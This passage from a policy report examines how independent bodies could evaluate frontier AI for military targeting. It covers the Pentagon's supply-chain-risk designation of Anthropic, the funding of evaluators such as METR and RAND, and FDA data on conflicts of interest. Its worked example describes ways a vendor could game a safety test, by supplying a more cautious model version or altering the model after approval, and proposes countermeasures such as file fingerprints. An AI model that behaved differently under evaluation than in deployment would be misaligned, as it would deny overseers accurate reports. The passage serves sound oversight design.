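The Pentagon's general position is easy to defend. A company that sells trucks does not choose where the army drives them, and most people would rather have the armed forces limited by Congress and the courts than by a chief executive. Software that a vendor can restrict in the middle of a war would be a real weakness. But Anthropic knew its model's faults better than the Pentagon did, and a seller is normally free to decline a sale. Hegseth's strategy had left out the department's AI ethics principles, so Anthropic's terms were among the few written limits that the Pentagon could not drop on its own.

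When negotiations failed, the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. Hegseth went further in February by designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk to national security", a label officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries. According to Vincent's (2026) report for DefenseScoop, the label in effect bars defense contractors from doing commercial business with the company.

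On March 9, Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts. It filed a complaint in federal court in San Francisco and asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the designation directly. *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026) sets out the complaint's five counts, which amount to three arguments: that the Pentagon skipped the procedure Congress had laid down, that it retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and that the government punished the company and cancelled its contracts without due process.

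The court rulings so far conflict. In the summer the San Francisco judge ruled for Anthropic and called the Pentagon's actions troubling and retaliatory. In September the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The appeals court's ruling matters more because Congress gave that court exclusive jurisdiction over such designations. Only the full appeals court or the Supreme Court could now overturn that ruling.

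Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court on October 20 to rehear the case. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They argued that the security label was a pretext, since the department had announced the penalty on social media before it took any formal steps or wrote a justification. They also warned that the ruling would show the Pentagon how it may treat every other contractor. They are advocates, and the best-known of them served under Democratic presidents, but their point about the order of events is strong. An agency that had found a genuine risk would normally have documented it before punishing anyone.

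Suppose an evaluator tests a model for the Pentagon and finds that it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones too often to be allowed to attack without a person's approval. That finding would be very close to Anthropic's second limit, with an error rate added. The Pentagon would probably find it hard to call the evaluator a supply-chain risk, because an evaluator supplies no part of any system, but officials could let the contract lapse, as DARPA did with JASON, or refuse the evaluator access to classified files, as the Missile Defense Agency did with MIT's experts. Neither step would require a public reason, and an evaluator would have much less chance than Anthropic of challenging it in court. Anthropic is also a large company with many other customers, while a nonprofit whose main client is the Pentagon could not afford two lawsuits against it.

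The designation could also limit what evaluators can examine. A research center that works for the Pentagon is itself a defense contractor, so it may be unable to buy access to Claude and would then have to compare the military's options without one of the strongest models. Other vendors have seen what happened to a competitor that refused a task the Pentagon wanted. This gives them a reason not to test whether their own models are unfit for such tasks, and to keep outside evaluators from running such tests.

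### Donors who are neither vendor nor buyer

Private donations let an evaluator avoid taking money from the companies or the armed forces. METR says independent funding has been crucial to its choice of research. It has grown quickly, with commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is about seven times what Congress allowed the American institute for fiscal 2024, though METR will presumably spend it over several years. Its donors include large foundations such as Pew and Packard, as well as the British AI Security Institute, so a government that relies on METR's findings helps to pay for them.

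METR refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. This rule probably costs it a lot of money, since many of those employees are rich and worry about the same risks as METR. METR's statement of the rule does not mention investors. METR receives money from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, and on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Schmidt took part in it. METR has published critical reviews of Anthropic, so it is hard to believe that this funding has softened its work. But if the Pentagon used METR to compare Claude with a competitor, the losing company would bring up METR's funding.

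Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Coefficient Giving, also invested in that round. The foundation, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the largest sources of money for research on AI risk. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows how much one donor can matter. Epoch, a nonprofit whose figures on AI progress officials and journalists often use, received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after grants of $2.7 million in March and $8.5 million in April 2025.

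RAND had earlier used Ford Foundation money to become less dependent on the Air Force. In the 2020s it also turned to donors for much of its research on AI. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations* describes a joint program to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR was to get about $17 million, leaving about $21 million for RAND. The Audacious Project, part of the TED conference organization, gathers money from many donors.

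RAND's grants from Open Philanthropy drew more criticism. In December 2023 Politico reported that the grants totaled more than $15 million that year, and that RAND had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting rules for the most powerful models. Critics objected that a billionaire's worries about AI catastrophe were reaching the White House through a think tank that officials regard as neutral. They argued that the focus on distant disasters drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Some added that strict rules would benefit the leading companies, which could afford to comply, and that people close to the foundation had ties to those companies.

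RAND's answer to its critics, printed in its donor-funded reports, is that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. There is no evidence that this is false, and RAND has a long record of reviewing its work before publishing it. Officials also wanted the advice, and few other organizations had people who could give it. But RAND's answer covers only the conclusions of its studies, and the critics mostly objected to which studies it did. A foundation that pays for ten reports on AI and biological weapons, and none on whether an AI system can identify a tank, has influenced policy even if every report is right.

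Donors have paid for work that neither a vendor nor a buyer would have ordered, including METR's reviews of Anthropic. But a foundation has no duty to renew a grant and can end its funding without explanation. When several advisers share the same few donors, one foundation's decision to stop funding could weaken most of them in the same year.

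## Comparing the cases, and rules for a body that judges frontier AI for military use

How far a vendor or a sponsor can steer an adviser depends on who pays, who picks the members, who picks the questions, who publishes and who can close the body. The main cases compare like this:

| Adviser | Who pays | Who picks members | Who picks questions | Who publishes | Who can close it | How its independence fared |
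|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Aerospace and IDA | Mostly one Pentagon sponsor | The center | Mostly the sponsor | Usually the sponsor decides | The sponsor, at a review every five years or sooner | Left the manufacturers; IDA's president broke its conflict rules, apparently without changing a study |
| JASON | Agencies that order studies | Existing members | Agencies, though JASON can refuse | Usually the agency | The office with the main contract | Refused DARPA's candidates in 2002; nearly closed then and in 2019 |
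| President's Science Advisory Committee | White House | President | Mostly the President | President | President | Garwin opposed the SST in public; Nixon later ended the committee |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Congress | A director, chosen by a bipartisan board | Committee chairs and the board | The office | Congress, through the budget | Refused to withdraw the Carter paper; lost its funding in 1995 |
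| 1998 review of TRW's software | Missile defense office | The review team's director | The office | The office | The office | Relied on the contractors' data |
| American Physical Society studies | The society and foundations | The society | The society | The society | The society | Stood up to the Pentagon; the 2022 report contained errors |
| Pentagon test office | Congress, through the Pentagon | President, with Senate approval | The law lists its duties | The director | Congress, but the secretary can shrink it | Lost about half its staff in 2025 |
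| Defense Science Board, its successor and the Defense Policy Board | Pentagon | Defense secretary | Pentagon officials, sometimes Congress | Pentagon | Defense secretary | Hegseth dismissed all members in 2025; many new ones have industry ties |
| Schmidt's AI commission | Congress | Congressional leaders and two secretaries | Congress | The commission | Closed on schedule in 2021 | Its chairman invested in AI companies; no proof that he steered contracts |
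| Project Meridian | Pentagon, through MITRE | The secretary chose the leaders | Defense secretary | MITRE writes the report | Pentagon | Vendors lead the study; a lawsuit is pending |
| METR | Donors | METR | METR, within the access companies allow | METR, after companies redact | Donors, or companies that refuse access | Criticized Anthropic, which redacted most of the best evidence |
| British and American AI institutes | Governments | Governments | Governments | The institutes | Governments | Need companies' consent to test unreleased models |

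The American Physical Society and METR control most of these decisions, but neither has a legal right to see what it judges. The Office of Technology Assessment and the Pentagon's test office had that right, at least with federal agencies, but politicians defunded the first and halved the staff of the second. A body that judges AI for the armed forces would need both the society's freedom and the test office's access, a combination no American adviser has kept for long.

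### Do financial ties change advice?

Weapons boards seldom vote in public, and their members' finances are mostly confidential, so nobody seems to have measured how financial ties affect their advice. Medicine has better data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs, and researchers can match many of the votes to the members' declared interests.

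*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the financial ties and votes of 1,379 members, who cast 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial interest was in the company that made the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) that members with no ties had. The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the results as probabilities. The average member had a 52 percent chance of voting for the company, and a member with a tie to that company alone had a 63 percent chance. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high and the chance was 84 percent.

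Members with ties to both the company and a competitor had odds only 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are too thin to show that ties to several companies cancel out. A rough calculation from the published p-values puts that ratio between about 0.8 and 1.75, a range that includes the 1.49 for members with a single tie. The advisory board figure is even less precise, somewhere between 1.6 and 15.

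The study also cannot separate influence from selection, because companies probably invite experts who already like their drugs. The difference matters little to someone choosing a committee, because a member who favors a vendor will do so whether or not the money caused it.

Other research on FDA committees is mixed. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that two earlier studies found no significant link between financial ties and votes. Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and the opposite link under a broader one. *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a 2020 review by Cochrane, an international network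 that assesses medical evidence, pooled four studies covering 629 committee reports. Favorable recommendations were 1.20 times as common where members had financial conflicts, with a margin of error from 0.99 to 1.45. Most of the studies in the review compared documents that also differed in other ways, such as the drug they covered.

Even a modest lean can decide a close vote. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, reports that when a committee voted in 2005 on the painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors, 93 percent of the votes by paid consultants to the industry favored the drugs, compared with 56 percent of the other votes. Without the consultants, the committee would have given different advice on two of the three drugs.

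The evidence on research that companies pay for is firmer. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer with other studies. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the company's product in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

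The manufacturers' studies in Cochrane's review did no worse than the others on the standard checks of method, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Inspecting the methods would therefore not have revealed what tilted the results. One plausible cause is the choice of question, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. An AI vendor could likewise run a sound test on easy images.

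Drug committees are an imperfect guide to military AI. They judge one product at a time, from trial data that the company has to submit, while an AI evaluator may see only what the vendor agrees to show. Unlike the FDA, the Pentagon buys the products it seeks advice on, and it may want approval as much as the vendor does. None of these studies measured pressure from a buyer. They also counted how members voted without checking who was right, so a vote for approval may have been correct.

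### Eight rules

These rules assume that Congress would create the body by statute. A contractor-run panel, such as JASON under MITRE, can fall outside both the advisory committee law and the criminal conflict-of-interest law, so the statute would have to impose equivalent duties.

1. At least three sources pay, none of them more than 40 percent, under agreements that last five years and end in different years. JASON survived 2019 because the nuclear weapons agency stepped in when the Pentagon's research office left, while Nixon's science committee had nobody else to turn to. Any private donor must have no stake in an AI vendor.
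2. Sitting members choose new ones within published criteria. JASON could refuse DARPA's three candidates because it controlled its own membership, but it also tended to pick people like its existing members. The criteria should therefore reserve seats for particular fields, such as statistics, weapons testing and the law of war, and let anyone nominate a candidate.
3. No member has a current financial interest in a frontier AI vendor or its rivals. Recusal is a poor substitute because section 208 rarely requires it for the broad subjects that boards discuss. The ban has to cover shares, options, fees, and money that goes to the member's laboratory or nonprofit.
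4. Vendors' experts testify as witnesses and leave before the members deliberate. Project Meridian instead made the head of SpaceX and the founder of Anduril co-directors.
5. The body can start its own studies, with a fifth of its budget set aside for them. The Pentagon's new science board cannot ask whether the department still follows its AI ethics principles unless an official or Congress tells it to.
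6. The body publishes an unclassified summary by a fixed deadline and deposits copies outside the Pentagon. The nuclear weapons agency kept JASON's unclassified findings on plutonium from the public for months.
7. The law guarantees access to the models, the vendor's test records and realistic missions. METR depends on invitations, and the Pentagon kept MIT's experts from the classified missile files. Access should also cover models that the Pentagon has barred its contractors from using, so that the body can compare them with the ones it buys.
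8. Only Congress can close the body, and the law sets a minimum number of staff. Without that minimum, a secretary could do what Hegseth did to the test office.

The publication rule requires outside copies because reports can easily be removed from a website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes how the Pentagon's test office took all its public reports off its website this summer. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to explain.

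Pham-Kanter detected no lean among members with ties to several companies, which leaves the ban on ties to rivals open to challenge. But a drug company usually loses sales when the FDA approves a competitor's product, whereas a finding that one AI model is safe enough to recommend targets helps to open the market for the rest. Ties to several AI vendors could therefore all push members the same way, as with the technology executives on Schmidt's AI commission.

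Indirect ties are easy to miss. The patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees rarely take money from drug companies themselves, but they often help run groups that do. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, found a representative with this kind of tie at 38 percent of meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 11 percent of meetings, the group had received money from the maker of the drug under review. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers counted a group as free of company money whenever they could not identify its donors. The FDA's disclosure form covers these ties under "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 percent of the form. An AI body's form should ask who funds every organization a member helps run.

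Rules on financial conflicts cannot identify members who have already made up their minds. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a National Academies chapter on FDA committees, separates financial conflicts from "intellectual bias". An AI researcher, for example, may have built a career on the claim that frontier models are dangerous, or that the danger is exaggerated. Excluding everyone with strong views would leave few people worth consulting, so the membership criteria should require a range of views and the body should publish members' dissents, a right the Office of Technology Assessment did not give its panelists.

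### A worked example

Suppose Congress sets up a body with 15 part-time members and a budget of $12 million a year. According to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, JASON cost about $7 million a year in 2019 and produced 12 to 15 reports. That is roughly half a million dollars per report. The new body would cost more because it would run its own tests. All the figures that follow are invented.

| Item | Cost per year |
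|---|---|
| 20 full-time staff | $5.0 million |
| 15 members, 30 days each at $1,500 a day | $0.7 million |
| Secure offices and computing | $2.5 million |
| Test data and outside testers | $1.5 million |
| Security review, lawyers and publishing | $0.8 million |
| Reserve | $1.5 million |

The Pentagon pays $4.8 million, the Energy Department $3.0 million, the Commerce Department $1.8 million and a foundation $2.4 million. After three years the reserve would hold $4.5 million, enough to replace the Pentagon's share for most of a year.

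The Pentagon asks whether a model is safe for target recommendation. The model would study drone images and intelligence reports and list vehicles to attack, and an officer would approve or reject each one. As the sponsor, the Pentagon could most easily bias the study by asking a narrower question, such as whether the model is more accurate on average than the software it replaces. The body proposes asking how often officers using the model would approve an attack on a civilian vehicle, compared with officers working without it, and in which conditions. It publishes both the Pentagon's question and its own. If the Pentagon insists on its wording, the body can use its reserved money to study the question it proposed.

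Next, before anyone runs the model, the members set the standard. The model may wrongly recommend fewer than one civilian vehicle in 200, and must meet this limit separately in each of five conditions. Staff will test it on 2,000 civilian vehicles per condition. A model that was wrong exactly once in 200 would make ten mistakes on average in such a test, and four or fewer only about 3 percent of the time, so the members accept at most four mistakes per condition. The vendor will want a single average over all conditions, or a standard that it can discuss after seeing the results. To prevent either change, the body files the standard with Congress's auditors at GAO before the tests begin.

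The images come from the sponsor's recordings of past missions. Officials could hand over only the clearest footage, or refuse to release the rest because secret sensors recorded it. So the staff ask for a list of all missions in the past two years, pick from it at random, and report any refusal in the summary. They also keep the images from the vendor, which could otherwise train the model on them.

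The vendor could supply a more cautious version of the model than the one soldiers will use, or change the model after the test. The staff therefore copy the model from the military's classified network and record a digital fingerprint of the file. If the fingerprint changes, the approval lapses until the body has tested the new version.

| Condition | Civilian vehicles wrongly recommended, out of 2,000 | Meets the standard? |
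|---|---|---|
| Open ground in daylight | 1 | Yes |
| Night | 3 | Yes |
| City traffic | 2 | Yes |
| Dust or smoke | 4 | Yes |
| Partly hidden vehicles | 52 | No |

The vendor can now argue that the model was never meant for partly hidden vehicles. Without them, it made 10 mistakes in 8,000, or one in 800. TRW's analysts also had a technical reason for leaving out the noisy part of the missile test. The sponsor can argue that if partly hidden vehicles appear in only 5 percent of missions, the weighted average is about one mistake in 400, which also meets the limit. But an enemy who learned of the weakness could park beside civilian trucks under trees, and the 5 percent would grow. The members accept the vendor's argument only if the software itself refuses to make recommendations when vehicles are partly hidden.

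An officer has the final say, so the staff also test officers. Forty of them judge 500 images each, half with the model's recommendations and half without, so that every image is judged once each way. In the four easier conditions, officers approve 6 attacks on civilian vehicles with the model and 40 without it. For partly hidden vehicles, they approve 31 with the model and 9 without it, because officers working alone tend not to attack what they cannot see clearly. The Pentagon could truthfully announce that the model cut the total from 49 to 37 and leave out the increase for partly hidden vehicles. It could also skew the test by sending officers whom the vendor has trained, or by giving them more time per image than they would have in combat. To prevent this, the staff choose the officers from a full roster and take the time limit from the records of real operations.

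The vendor's engineers then testify. They explain that the model guesses a vehicle's type from whatever part is visible, and they suggest making it decline to guess when less than half is showing. A professor might have needed weeks to work that out. But financial ties are associated with favorable testimony. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence about committee members, but public speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favorably. So the engineers state their interests first, submit their evidence in writing, and do not meet members privately. An engineer with no ties gets the same file and responds to their testimony.

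Before the vote, two members disclose that the vendor has just offered them seats on an advisory board, and both step aside. The FDA figures suggest that two such members could affect the outcome. If each of 15 members had a 52 percent chance of voting yes, and they voted independently, a majority would vote yes about 56 percent of the time. If two of them instead had an 84 percent chance, that would rise to about 69 percent. The remaining 13 members vote 11 to 2 that the model meets the standard in four conditions and fails in the fifth, and the two dissenters explain their reasons in the report.

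The body has 60 days to publish its summary. The sponsor could try to withhold it by classifying the whole text, calling it part of the department's internal deliberations, or delaying its review. Under the rules, security officers may remove only classified facts and must give a written reason for each removal. On the sixtieth day the summary goes to GAO and the Library of Congress, whether or not the Pentagon has finished its review. The summary reports that the model failed in one of five conditions, at about five times the permitted rate. Only the classified report names that condition. The summary advises the armed forces not to use the model to recommend targets until the software blocks the condition.

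The study takes 20 weeks and costs about $1.6 million, roughly a seventh of the year's budget. The sponsor can still ignore the findings, field a newer version without waiting for a test, or decline to renew its share of the money. The body can survive without that money because it has other payers and a reserve, but it cannot make anyone follow its advice.

### Objections

Evidence from drug committees partly answers the concern that too few experts lack industry ties. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined 17 meetings on opioid painkillers, for which the FDA sent members 496 invitations. Members stepped aside or the FDA excluded them 15 times, about 3 percent, and only one member needed a financial waiver. But the United States has many more doctors who understand painkillers than engineers who understand frontier models, and the figures leave out experts the FDA never invited.

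Cooper and Golec found stronger evidence against a strict ban. After Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise of the FDA's committees fell sharply and their votes for approval rose. Other changes at the FDA may partly explain this, but it is a serious warning, since a panel with less expertise may be easier to persuade.

The body can limit the damage because it needs perhaps four or five people who have built frontier models, rather than 15, plus statisticians, test engineers and officers who have chosen targets. It can also question the vendors' engineers as witnesses. Former employees of AI companies could join after selling their shares. For a skill that nobody else has, the statute could allow a waiver for a single study, with the same disclosure required of the FDA, which must publish the type and size of the interest at least 15 days before the meeting.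 Some good candidates will still refuse to give up valuable shares, and the body will be somewhat less expert without them.

Twenty weeks is also a long time when the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release. The American Physical Society's boost-phase study and the Office of Technology Assessment lost some influence because their work was slow. Much of the time in the example goes into collecting and labeling images, which the staff could reuse, so evaluating a second model might take six or seven weeks. They would need fresh images now and then, in case the old ones leak. During an evaluation, the Pentagon could use the model for paperwork.

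A new body would also have trouble getting security clearances for its staff. Peck (2026), in *The Pentagon's research infrastructure is 'deteriorating,' study finds*, reported that clearance backlogs and slow hiring were already holding back military research. A permanent staff would help, because people who already hold clearances can start work as soon as a question arrives. But if a vendor releases a new model every two months, the body will sometimes publish a verdict on a version that soldiers no longer use.

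A published summary can be useful without revealing secrets, though defense officials may say otherwise. It can give the verdict, the number of conditions tested and the size of the failure, while leaving out facts an enemy could exploit, such as the condition in which a targeting model fails. Officials also withhold text that is not secret, as the nuclear weapons agency did with JASON's findings on plutonium. If a rule required a reason for each deletion, officials could still give bad reasons, but Congress could see the pattern.

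The last objection is that people may ignore an adviser they don't control. FAS's *JASON Abides* (2020) acknowledges that demand for such independent evaluations is limited, and that independence does not make an adviser right or effective. But advice can matter a great deal when someone with power has asked for it. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department official, paid JASON $20,000 to review a proposed "hafnium bomb", whose backers promised a weapon the size of a hand grenade with the force of a small nuclear weapon. JASON found fatal flaws in the idea, and Congress soon ended the program, according to POGO. Zimmerman was praising a review he had paid for, and Congress may have had other reasons, but the review cost very little compared with the program.

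The statute could tie the body's work to a decision in the same way. The Pentagon could not use a model for target recommendation until the body had reported, unless the secretary signed a public statement explaining why the armed forces could not wait. The body would have no veto, so its schedule could not hold up an urgent war, but the secretary would be publicly responsible for going ahead without its report. The drawback is that vendors would have much more reason to put pressure on members if a report could delay a sale, and a secretary would be more tempted to ask Congress to abolish the body.
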